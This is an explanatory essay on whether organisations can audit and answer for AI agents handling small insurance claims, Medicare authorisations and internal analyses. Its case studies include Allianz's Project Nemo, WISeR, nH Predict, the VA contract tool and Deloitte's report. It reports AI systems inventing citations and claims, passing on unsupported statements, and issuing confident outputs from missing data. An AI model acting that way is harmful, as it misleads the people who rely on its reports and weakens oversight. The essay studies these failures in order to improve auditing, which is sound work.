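# Delegating low-stakes decisions to AI agents: can organisations still audit them and answer for them?

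## What is being delegated, and what would it mean to audit it?

Delegating low-stakes decisions to AI agents means letting software make small decisions that employees used to make, such as whether to pay a minor insurance claim, what to conclude about a supplier in an internal analysis, or which terms to accept in a contract worth a few thousand dollars. Insurers, companies and public bodies delegate these decisions because there are many of them and each matters little, and they inspect few of the results for the same reason. They still have to answer for all of them to customers, auditors and sometimes courts, but it is open to dispute whether they can.

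### One small claim

In an invented case, a traveller's suitcase comes off the carousel with a broken wheel. She claims $180 under a policy that covers accidental damage to luggage, excludes wear and tear, and requires claims within 30 days. Checking whether she claimed in time means applying a fixed rule. Anyone who can read two dates gets the same answer, and ordinary software has done this sort of work for decades. Deciding whether the wheel broke by accident or wore out takes judgment. The policy narrows that decision but doesn't settle it, so somebody has to weigh a photograph and two lines of description against the words "wear and tear", and two competent people can reach different answers.

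An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to work through several steps towards a goal, and it can use tools or change records as well as produce text. The model is usually a large language model, which has learned to write replies by training on huge quantities of text. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides an agent's tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. In the suitcase case, an agent might open the photograph and the policy, compare the damage with past claims, issue a payment or a refusal, and write to the traveller. A chatbot that only advised a clerk would leave the last two steps to the clerk. Stein notes that how far an agent goes before a person steps in depends on how its operator configures it, not on which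 tools it has.

A low-stakes decision is one where a single error does little harm and can usually be reversed. The suitcase claim qualifies, though less clearly than it seems to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the features of a task that should govern how freely it is delegated. They include criticality (how bad a failure would be), reversibility, and verifiability (how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome). The claim's criticality is low, at least for the insurer, though the $180 may matter more to the traveller. The claim is only partly reversible. The paper counts sending an external email as irreversible, and the agent both sends such emails and moves money. The insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later, but only if someone notices the mistake, and it will rarely try to recover $180 that it should not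 have paid. Verifiability may also be poor, since the photograph might never settle the point. "Low-stakes" therefore describes the size of one mistake. Such mistakes may still be hard to find, and over many decisions they may add up to a large loss.

Suppose the agent refuses the claim and the traveller complains. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things the insurer then needs. Accountability means that someone can establish whether the decision followed policy and who must answer for it, perhaps the claims manager who wrote the agent's instructions or the executive who approved its use. Auditability means that the system leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. In this case, the photograph, the version of the policy in force, the agent's instructions and a record of the steps it took would all have to survive unaltered. An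 audit reconstructs the decision from that evidence and checks it against a stated standard. The paper holds that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", and it divides auditability into five dimensions, from whether the record shows what the agent did to whether anyone could have tampered with it.

They also argue that auditors cannot answer basic questions about most deployed agent systems with confidence. Their paper is a position paper, and the existing software it measures is open-source agent projects, not the live systems of insurers or public agencies. It is therefore better read as a warning about common tooling than as a finding about any particular claims department.

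### How organisations delegate to people

No large organisation checks every decision its staff make. Tomašev and colleagues describe this difficulty using two long-standing ideas from management theory. The principal–agent problem arises when someone hands a task to another party who has different motives and may withhold information about how the work went. ("Agent" here is the economist's term for anyone who acts on another's behalf.) Span of control is the number of workers one manager can effectively oversee. Managers can supervise routine work with small consequences more loosely than sensitive work, which needs close and expensive oversight.

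A claims department manages all this with familiar controls. Junior adjusters have authority to settle claims up to a limit, say $500, and pass larger ones to a senior colleague. Written policy explains what counts as wear and tear, with examples. A supervisor reads a sample of closed files every month. Customers who think a decision is wrong can complain or appeal, which brings the case back to the department.

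Under this arrangement nobody reads most ordinary decisions, and the department accepts that because each safeguard makes up for gaps in the others. The authority limit caps the damage from any one error. Complaints take the department little effort because customers find the errors, but they give a skewed picture. A traveller who received too much does not write in, and many people whom an insurer wrongly refuses give up. The sample exists partly to catch errors that nobody complains about.

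All four devices carry over to AI agents, some of them rather well. Software can enforce a payment cap more strictly than a memo can. The informal part of supervision carries over badly. A human adjuster who receives a strange instruction may ask about it, and colleagues may mention over lunch that the same repair shop keeps turning up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an old term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without stopping to think. They argue that in present AI systems this zone covers any request that does not trigger a safety filter or conflict with a system instruction. They want agents that can recognise an ambiguous request and challenge it or ask a person, as good clerks do without anyone having to design that behaviour.

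Of the four devices, the monthly sample comes closest to an audit, and it shows where auditing a judgment gets hard. The supervisor can check procedure directly, such as whether the adjuster opened the photograph, whether the claim was under the limit and whether someone approved the exception. Nian and colleagues concentrate on rules of this sort, which a machine can test against a record. But a decision can pass every such test and still be wrong about the wheel. To check that, the supervisor has to decide the claim afresh and compare answers, which auditors call re-performance. If the answers differ, either the adjuster or the supervisor may be mistaken. How much weight a mismatch deserves depends on how often competent people agree when they look at the same file.

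### How far professionals agree

*Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports measurements of noise in insurance. Noise is unwanted variability in judgments that ought to be identical, whereas bias is their average error. Sibony describes how to measure noise in the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. In a noise audit, many people are given the same problem and the auditor measures how far their answers differ. If the participants confer or hear the boss's view first, their answers differ less and the audit understates the noise.

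Staff at a large insurance company wrote realistic cases and gave each one to several professionals. The measure was the difference between two randomly chosen professionals' figures, divided by the average of the two. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference was 55% among underwriters, who set premiums, and 43% among claims adjusters, who estimate the value of claims. It also reports that 828 senior executives, when asked how much variation they would expect in expert judgments, gave a median answer of 10%.

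A gap of 43% means that if two adjusters' figures for a claim average $1,000, one is about $785 and the other about $1,215.

Professional judgments also vary widely outside insurance. MindBlog (2021), excerpting an essay by the same three authors, describes a 1981 study in which 208 federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The mean sentence was seven years, and the sentences chosen by two random judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. Sibony reports that at an investment firm that ran its own noise audit, any two analysts' valuations of the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average.

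These figures should be applied with care to an AI agent handling suitcase claims, because the underwriting cases involved large sums. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman gives the example of insuring financial firms against fraud. A $180 claim leaves less room to differ, and adjusters may well agree more often about broken wheels. A noise audit also measures disagreement, not error, because it can be run without knowing the right answer. Still, it shows that people are wrong to count every difference between the agent and one human reviewer as the agent's mistake, which they do without noticing. If an agent's valuation differs from a supervisor's by 20%, that is less than half the typical gap between two of the insurer's own adjusters.

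Sibony thinks algorithms are more consistent than people because they have no moods and produce the same judgments until someone changes them. That is true of a fixed formula but only partly true of language models, which usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same file can get a different answer on a second run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. At a common setting for that randomness, a model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, and different models agreed with one another 76% of the time. For human graders, the paper cites agreement of 81% in one earlier study and 66% in another. On questions of legal interpretation, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with each other much more than models did. Neither paper tested claims handling, but together they make it plausible that a model is somewhat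 more consistent than a group of professionals, though unlikely to be perfectly consistent.

Sibony concedes that an algorithm can have a systematic bias, often one it learned from human judgments. If fifty adjusters misread "wear and tear", they will do so in different ways and some of their errors will cancel, but a single consistent model will repeat the same misreading in every file. Mistakes that share a cause are called correlated errors, and averaging over a large caseload does not remove them.

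### The cost of reading every file

An insurer could avoid most of these puzzles by having a person check every decision. Suppose it decides 2,000,000 small claims a year and a reviewer spends five minutes on each. The reviews would take about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly 100 full-time staff, and cost $6.7 million at an assumed $40 an hour. If a clerk working without AI would have needed ten minutes per claim, reviewing everything would use up half the labour the agent saved. Reviewing one claim in a hundred would take one employee about a year.

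Meanwhile the cost of producing the decisions keeps falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. They found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, which would cut the price of two million such questions from $600,000 to $800. A claim file with photographs and several tool calls takes far more computation than an exam question. But even if each claim cost a hundred times as much as a question, the insurer would pay $80,000 to have every claim decided, a little over 1% of what it would pay people to check them.

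The exact rate of price decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full report behind the Epoch AI article, dates the 13-fold rate from 2023, while the article applies it to five years and acknowledges that the evidence for the longer period is coarser. The decline also slows over time, to about 4.7-fold a year two years after a given level of performance first appears. Even these slower rates do not make full review practical, because reviewers' wages do not fall nearly as fast.

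A reader commenting under the article made a better objection, that benchmark prices leave out the retries, the checking software and the human who signs off, and that this "price of trust" probably falls much more slowly. This is a problem for the insurer because, as the decision itself becomes nearly free, checking becomes almost the whole cost of the process and so the obvious thing to cut. Tomašev and colleagues observe that in high-consequence work, the expense of monitoring an AI may make a human cheaper. For small claims, monitoring less is an easier way for the organisation to save money.

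### From reading to acting

Outsiders cannot easily see how far agents have moved from advising to acting, because companies seldom publish what their agents do. Stein's study examined the tools available to agents. Many agents connect to outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard under which a small program, an MCP server, offers an agent one or more tools. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026, and had a language model classify them as tools for perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen experts, each labelling 100 tools, agreed with these classifications 81% of the time.

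Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% of downloads of tools from registered companies. The growth came mostly from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer and are harder to restrict than a tool that does one thing. Action tools are still a minority of the tools published, at 36%.

The number of servers able to make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payments seem to have kept pace with the general expansion, though the comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools. Many of the payment tools handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer is difficult to undo.

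For claims departments and benefit offices, the evidence is indirect. A download does not show that any agent ever used the tool, and Stein warns that the figures may reflect what developers are trying out more than what firms run every day. Software development accounts for 90% of server downloads, against 5% for business management, finance and customer service together. Public data would also miss an insurer's private connection to its own payment system. Stein also cites a survey of organisations deploying agents in which 68% limited how far agents could proceed on their own, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, which would still be ample for the suitcase example.

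### Two answers

If an organisation reads one decision in a hundred, can it still establish whether the other ninety-nine followed its policy, and say who answers for them?

One answer is that organisations are losing the ability to audit these decisions. Nian and colleagues argue that agents take actions that their logs record badly or not at all. The reasons an agent gives for a refusal may differ from what actually produced it. No colleague witnessed the decision, and an error that would once have been limited to one adjuster's cases now affects the entire caseload. On this view, an organisation that signs off on such a process is vouching for something it has not seen.

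The opposite view is that organisations never saw much of how people made these decisions, and can see more of how agents make them. A human adjuster leaves a line or two in the file and cannot decide the same claim afresh. An insurer can log every step an agent takes, and can replay a past case by running it through the same system again to see whether the decision is the same. At the prices above, it could replay all two million claims every year, which would give it a regular noise audit of a kind most companies have never run. Kahneman and Sibony's work partly supports this view by showing how weak the human baseline can be. But their case for algorithms concerns consistency, and a perfectly consistent system may still leave no record that an auditor could use.

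## How do AI agents handle small insurance and benefit claims?

The German insurer Allianz has used AI agents in Australia since July 2025 to handle home contents claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. One storm can lead to many of these claims, each for a few hundred dollars. Allianz calls the system Project Nemo and has described what each agent does, so the project is a fair test of whether an insurer can see more of an agent's work than of a human adjuster's.

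### One claim through Project Nemo

Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an imaginary customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and claims online. Seven agents work on her claim. Allianz explains what each agent does but not what it records or how often it is wrong, so the records and errors suggested here are inferences from the agents' tasks.

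A planner agent starts the workflow, and its log should show which agents ran, in what order and on what data. If the planner attached the claim to the wrong policy, every later agent could do its job correctly but with the wrong facts. A cyber agent oversees data security and would leave a record of which files the other agents opened. That record might show that no customer data leaked, but it would be little help in checking whether Laura's receipt was genuine.

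The coverage agent checks whether Laura's policy pays for food spoiled in severe weather. This step is the easiest to audit if the record names the clause and policy version, because a supervisor can read the same clause. A mistake here would also spread furthest, because an agent working from last year's wording would misjudge every affected claim in the same way, and each file would still look complete.

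The weather agent confirms that a weather event matches the claim, presumably recording the weather, date and place. But a storm over Adelaide doesn't prove that Laura's street lost power, let alone for 20 hours. The insurer would need records from the electricity network to prove that. A customer who never lost power could pass the weather check, and one caught in a small local blackout could fail it.

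The fraud agent looks for signs of fraud and would leave a score or a list of flags. An honest customer it wrongly flags may complain about the delay, but if it misses a dishonest one, Allianz pays the claim and the file looks like an honest customer's. The payout agent then calculates the amount. Anyone can repeat its arithmetic, but by the time somebody checks, the food has been thrown away, and Laura's word may be the only evidence of whether it was worth A$250 or A$180.

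The audit agent comes last. It reviews the process, summarises the other agents' decisions and passes the summary to a person, who decides whether to pay. Allianz does not say that this agent reassesses any part of the claim, although readers might expect that from its name. If the coverage agent had misread the policy, the summary would probably report that Laura was covered, and the reviewer would find the mistake only by opening the policy. The reviewer's approval should leave a name and a time in the file, but it would not show whether the reviewer looked at anything beyond the summary.

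Laura's claim reaches the reviewer less than five minutes after she files it. Settling such a claim used to take four days or more and now takes a day or a few hours, a cut that Allianz puts at 80%. Nearly all of that time passes after the agents have finished, so an insurer that wanted to go faster would have to shorten the wait for the human decision or drop that decision.

Allianz's accounts of human review don't quite match. In the first, Allianz executive Maria Janssen says that "payout decisions are never automated". A later article, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, says only that "potential rejections" go to experienced claims handlers. Both could be true if one person authorises every payment and a more senior one reviews the likely refusals. But if likely refusals are now the only claims that reach a person, a wrong payment can go out without anyone having seen it. The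 accounts of Nemo's progress also differ. Announcing an award in April, Allianz Australia (2026) described a pilot with the "potential" to cut times by about 80%, but the parent company had already reported that saving as achieved.

Managers also have dashboards that compare the agents' outputs with the outcome of each claim. These would reveal a reviewer who often overrules the agents. They are much less useful for catching mistaken recommendations that a reviewer has approved, because then the output and the outcome match.

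### Payment without a sign-off

Allianz's pet insurance in Germany goes further by automating simple claims, according to the same article. The customer uploads an invoice, software extracts the text, and AI models check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. Uncertain cases go to a person. In 2025, 49.7% of the pet claims went through with no person involved, and simple ones were paid within a few hours. This looks more like a fixed sequence of checks than a team of agents choosing their next steps, but either way software pays the claim.

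An auditor examining one of these payments would have no reviewer to question. The closest substitute is whoever decided how certain the system must be before it pays. That threshold also determines which claims staff see, and it may select the wrong ones. The system sends a blurred invoice to staff but may pay a clear one for treatment the dog never had. The error rate among claims that staff handle is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among the rest, and Allianz gives neither.

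Even so, leaving out the human sign-off may do less harm for vet bills than for spoiled food. A vet's invoice shows a price and a date, so more of the work is applying rules, and a reviewer who sees only the invoice might add very little. Allianz tells customers in its privacy notices when it may handle a case fully automatically. Customers can always reach a human, and those with a reason to object will do so.

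### How far claims agents have spread

By late 2026 insurers were using agents on live claims, but the evidence doesn't show that most insurers relied on them. Insurer Brain, an industry wiki, lists multi-agent systems at Allianz, Swiss Re, Generali and the software supplier Shift Technology. It also cites the consultancy BCG's finding that only 7% of insurers had scaled AI beyond pilots. That figure covers AI in general, so the share with claims agents at scale is presumably smaller. In March 2026 Allianz's internal register listed more than 900 AI uses of all kinds. Allianz is considering agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage, where a wrong decision would usually cost more than one on a spoiled-food claim.

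Public opinion gives insurers a reason to keep a person at the end of the claims process, regardless of how much that person contributes. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, only 5% were open to AI deciding insurance claims without human review, and almost half wanted AI to have no part in those decisions (Insurance Journal, *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions*, 2026).

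### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Public bodies have also begun to use AI on benefit claims. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, is running a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot shows how decisions to refuse medical care, which are not low-stakes, can end up in a process designed for routine sorting.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, started the pilot in six states on January 1, 2026. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and face a review before Medicare pays. Either way, a private technology company reviews the case using AI. Such checks had been rare in traditional Medicare. A 2016 report found that staff manually reviewed fewer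 than 1% of claims.

In the WISeR pilot, CMS requires a licensed clinician to make every final refusal. Virtix Health handles Washington state, and its *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* explains that the AI may approve a request but never refuse one. The companies' decisions are nearly final, because Medicare's regional contractors, which still process the claims, must deny a claim if the company has refused the request behind it. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded that the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from the contractors to the companies.

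GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress as a new rule. It found that authority had moved to the companies, but it did not find that software makes the refusals, and it called the pilot's effect on coverage decisions unclear. The health department says the criteria for coverage have not changed.

Another worry is that CMS pays the companies out of the spending that their refusals avert, except where a refusal is overturned on resubmission or appeal. A poor quality score lowers the payment by only 5–10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing the government. A company therefore keeps most of its fee for a wrong refusal unless someone contests it successfully.

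The figures published so far do not show how often the companies are wrong. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that in Texas, where Cohere Health runs the reviews, about 62% of requests are approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. So of every 100 requests, 38 fail at first and 22 of those later succeed. This is some evidence that physicians do not simply confirm the first result, though part of the change may come from doctors sending in missing paperwork. EFF's records show that in Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and that Virtix and one other company together refused over 20,000. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could be correct. To find out, independent clinicians would have to redo a sample of the reviews.

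Some refused patients could not have known that they had a decision to appeal. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters that CMS sent to the companies in the pilot's first three months. One company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days when the limit was three. Another, Zyter, had sent no decision letters, and doctors complained that Virtix's were blank or incomplete. CMS also told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Zyter replied that its faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson adds that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. The best evidence on delay is a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, where procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks to be approved.

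WISeR was still running in early December 2026. Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to repeal it in a party-line vote in July, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The temporary spending law that leaves the pilot running expires on December 11, which gives opponents in Congress another chance to try to end it. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

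### How a forecast might become a refusal

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest private insurer in Medicare, concerns nH Predict, an older and simpler tool built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million earlier ones and forecasts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital, but it doesn't take actions as an AI agent does. Such a forecast can help plan a discharge, and a doctor who disagrees can ignore it.

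The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the forecasts instead of doctors' judgment to cut off payment. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

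Potter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours. If staff did work to that target, a doctor could have signed every refusal and still had almost no freedom to depart from the forecast. A triage tool can determine outcomes in this way without anyone giving it the authority to decide. Estimating a length of stay looks low-stakes when somebody can correct the estimate, but once managers hold staff to it, the estimate determines when payment for care stops. A successful appeal months later can't restore the weeks of therapy a patient missed.

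No court has found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the company disputes that it does. It objected to two of the plaintiffs' requests for information about the tool, saying they rested on that "faulty premise". In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly left the question for later. The surviving claims are about contract and rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The order requires the company to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was designed to replace physicians, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it, but allows it to withhold the source code, the data and the rules.

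The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the tool contributed to the increase, but other changes the company made could also explain it. The increase also doesn't show which refusals were wrong.

The case is moving slowly. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for treating the suit as a class action. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. In another suit, the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of letting doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second.

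### Wrong refusals and wrong payments

News coverage and social media posts often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 refusals, patients appealed 20 and won 18. Nobody tested the other 9,980, so an auditor with only the appeals to go on could put the error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those refusals were correct, to nearly 100%, if all were wrong.

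Most refusals in larger datasets also go unexamined because nobody appeals them. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. They refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals and upheld about 2%. KFF notes that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. In traditional Medicare in 2022, before WISeR, people appealed 6.4% of refusals and won 28.7% of those appeals. The two success rates may differ because one system refuses requests more carefully, or because different people appeal for different reasons.

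People who are wrongly refused have a reason to report it, and some do, but a wrong payment usually affects only the person who benefits from it. According to EFF, about a month before WISeR launched in Ohio, a company called Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was unfinished and said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Doctors in Ohio later described delays and patients in pain on feedback forms. If Innovaccer also approved treatments that Medicare shouldn't have covered, neither the doctors nor the patients had any reason to mention it.

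The payer therefore has to find wrong payments itself. Allianz expects another of its tools, the Insurance Copilot, to reduce overpayments on motor and property claims, which requires the insurer to check its own payments. A payer that checks badly can demand money back from people who don't owe it, as Australia's government did in its Robodebt scheme.

An insurer that relies on complaints to find an agent's errors can miss most of them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent decides 100,000 food spoilage claims, wrongly refuses 500 and overpays 4,000 by A$60 each. If refused customers appeal as often as Medicare Advantage patients do, the insurer will hear about only about 58 of the 4,500 errors, all of them refusals. Nobody will complain about the A$240,000 in overpayments. A manager who judged the agent by complaints would make it more generous, so complaints would fall while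 overpayments rose. If the manager made it stricter to save money, it would wrongly refuse more people, most of whom would never appeal.

Allianz's practice in Nemo of sending likely refusals to experienced staff is sensible, because a refusal can harm a customer. But it doesn't help find the 4,000 overpayments. To find those, someone has to reopen claims that the insurer has already paid and no customer has questioned.

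## What changes when agents write an organisation's internal analyses?

Companies and public bodies now use AI to compare suppliers, summarise long files and pick out contracts to cut. Each document looks low-stakes because a person will read it before anyone acts on it. An insurer that suspects it overpaid a claim can work out what it should have paid, but an internal analysis ends in prose and a recommendation, so there is no amount to recalculate.

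An auditor would struggle to estimate an error rate for internal analyses written by agents. An analysis often has no single right answer, so re-performance is even less conclusive than it is for a claim.

An analysis can also contain a serious omission even when every sentence in it is true. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI tax agents, a homeowner called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. One agent correctly answered that on either date she would meet the residence requirement for a tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit. It didn't mention that she would lose the exemption around the end of August 2027, because she must have lived in the condo for two of the five years before the sale. An auditor who checked each sentence would pass the answer, and only a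 reader who already knew the rule would notice the missing deadline.

### From source documents to a decision

Suppose a company is deciding whether to renew a $9,000 contract with the firm that services its air conditioning. The site log shows that the firm was late for 6 of 40 visits, 5 of them during one week of floods. An agent summarises the log and reports that the firm was late 15% of the time. Another agent uses the summary to write a memo on suppliers, which mentions "recurring lateness". A manager reads the memo and lets the contract lapse, noting in the file only that the firm was unreliable. A year later, an agent compiling a list of suppliers to avoid finds the manager's note and adds the firm.

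The 15% is correct, but the summary omits the floods, and nobody who read only the later documents could have known to ask about them. The company has also lost the record of where each statement behind its judgment came from. The memo may cite the summary instead of the log, and the manager's note cites nothing, so an auditor who starts from the lapsed contract has no link to follow back.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in three open-source research systems, in which several agents search the web and write a report with citations. They compared sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the passages copied from a single document were faulty. When an agent summarised everything a search had returned, 62% of its sentences contained a mistake, as did 71% of the sentences in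 the next agent's research notes. A mistake could be a missing citation, but most of the mistakes in the notes were statements that the agent's material didn't support.

Another agent assembled the final report, in which 59% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. In one case, a searching agent made up a claim and the next two agents passed it on faithfully, so checking either of those two alone would have found nothing wrong.

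The study covered only 20 research questions, and its judge was a language model that agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. AI-Q used a small model to take notes and a much stronger one to write the report, and Hirsch and colleagues suspect that weak models caused many of the errors. An organisation that uses a small model for notes to save money may get a fluent report based on poor notes. Still, the researchers could find the agent responsible for an error because the software had kept every intermediate text, which supports the view that machine work can be easier to audit.

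### The Veterans Affairs contract list

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote a tool to sort contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and he finished the first version of the tool on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and its results and reported that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them.

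The tool was a fixed two-step script, simpler than an agent, but it did an analyst's job. First, a language model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. Then it decided whether the contract was munchable and gave a reason. The prompt included instructions to spare work "directly supporting patient care" and to flag services that VA staff could perform themselves, but it did not explain how the VA operates or which contracts the law requires.

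ProPublica also published a line-by-line analysis of the prompt. In both steps, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of a contract, about 2,500 words. OpenAI's newer models could take more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for. For one contract, the model entered "not found" in every field and still labelled it "munchable", on the assumption that it was for administrative support. The VA was actually paying for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The model also flagged internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed" from patient care.

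The model also listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. A reviewer with one contract summary might have believed the figure, but anyone who sorted the whole list by value would have seen it repeated. Correlated errors can be easier to spot across a caseload than in a single file, if someone reviews the whole caseload. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the values. The correct ones were already in public databases.

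Somebody had reviewed the tool's output and amended the prompt, but ProPublica found that every clarification made in response to an earlier error dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained the tool wasn't aggressive enough.

The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, replied that VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review a contract multiple times before the department cancels or reduces it. Lavingia also said that no contract ended "without human review". The published numbers are consistent with this. VA officials said they had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. If staff had simply followed the list, the overlap should have been much larger. But the true overlap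 may be larger than two dozen, because the department did not release a reliable list of cancellations. ProPublica reported that two senators who asked for an investigation called the list the department gave them in May "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

Even if people reviewed every cancellation, that wouldn't show what they relied on. Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the contracts labelled "munchable" at the top. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions. An auditor can read the model's instructions, the text it received about the ceiling lifts, and its stated reasons. No comparable public record shows why an official cancelled the gene-sequencing contract, or whether that official read anything beyond the label.

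### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review whether its Targeted Compliance Framework followed law and policy. The framework is a partly automated system that penalises people on welfare who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025.

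Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The client had agreed to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. Near the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Formatting citations was probably the lowest-stakes task in the project. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

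Deloitte's client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, also failed to notice that some of the sources didn't exist. Emails show that three days before delivery, its staff sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including broken links and missing page numbers, but didn't question whether the sources were real.

After the report was published, Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to the Associated Press (2025). The report also quoted a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this worse than the invented books, because the government would rely on the report's account of the law.

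Confirming that the source existed would not have revealed another error. The report cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to a journalist's query, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released with its letters to Deloitte, the report used the article to support a point about software design, but Carney was arguing against overly restrictive conditions on welfare. The department later checked each reference in a spreadsheet, marking it "accurate" or "review required". Its notes cover whether the source existed and whether details such as the date were right, so a real source that didn't support the sentence could still have passed.

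Deloitte issued a corrected report on September 26. The public notice for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", but Deloitte had also rewritten its summary of the court case. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used AI. In its covering letter, Deloitte said this disclosure concerned the agreed code analysis. The letter did not mention the citation tools, although Deloitte had already acknowledged that they had produced errors. Deloitte and its client also disagreed about what Deloitte had admitted and when. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that the client knew what had caused the errors, and the client replied that nobody had told it AI was responsible.

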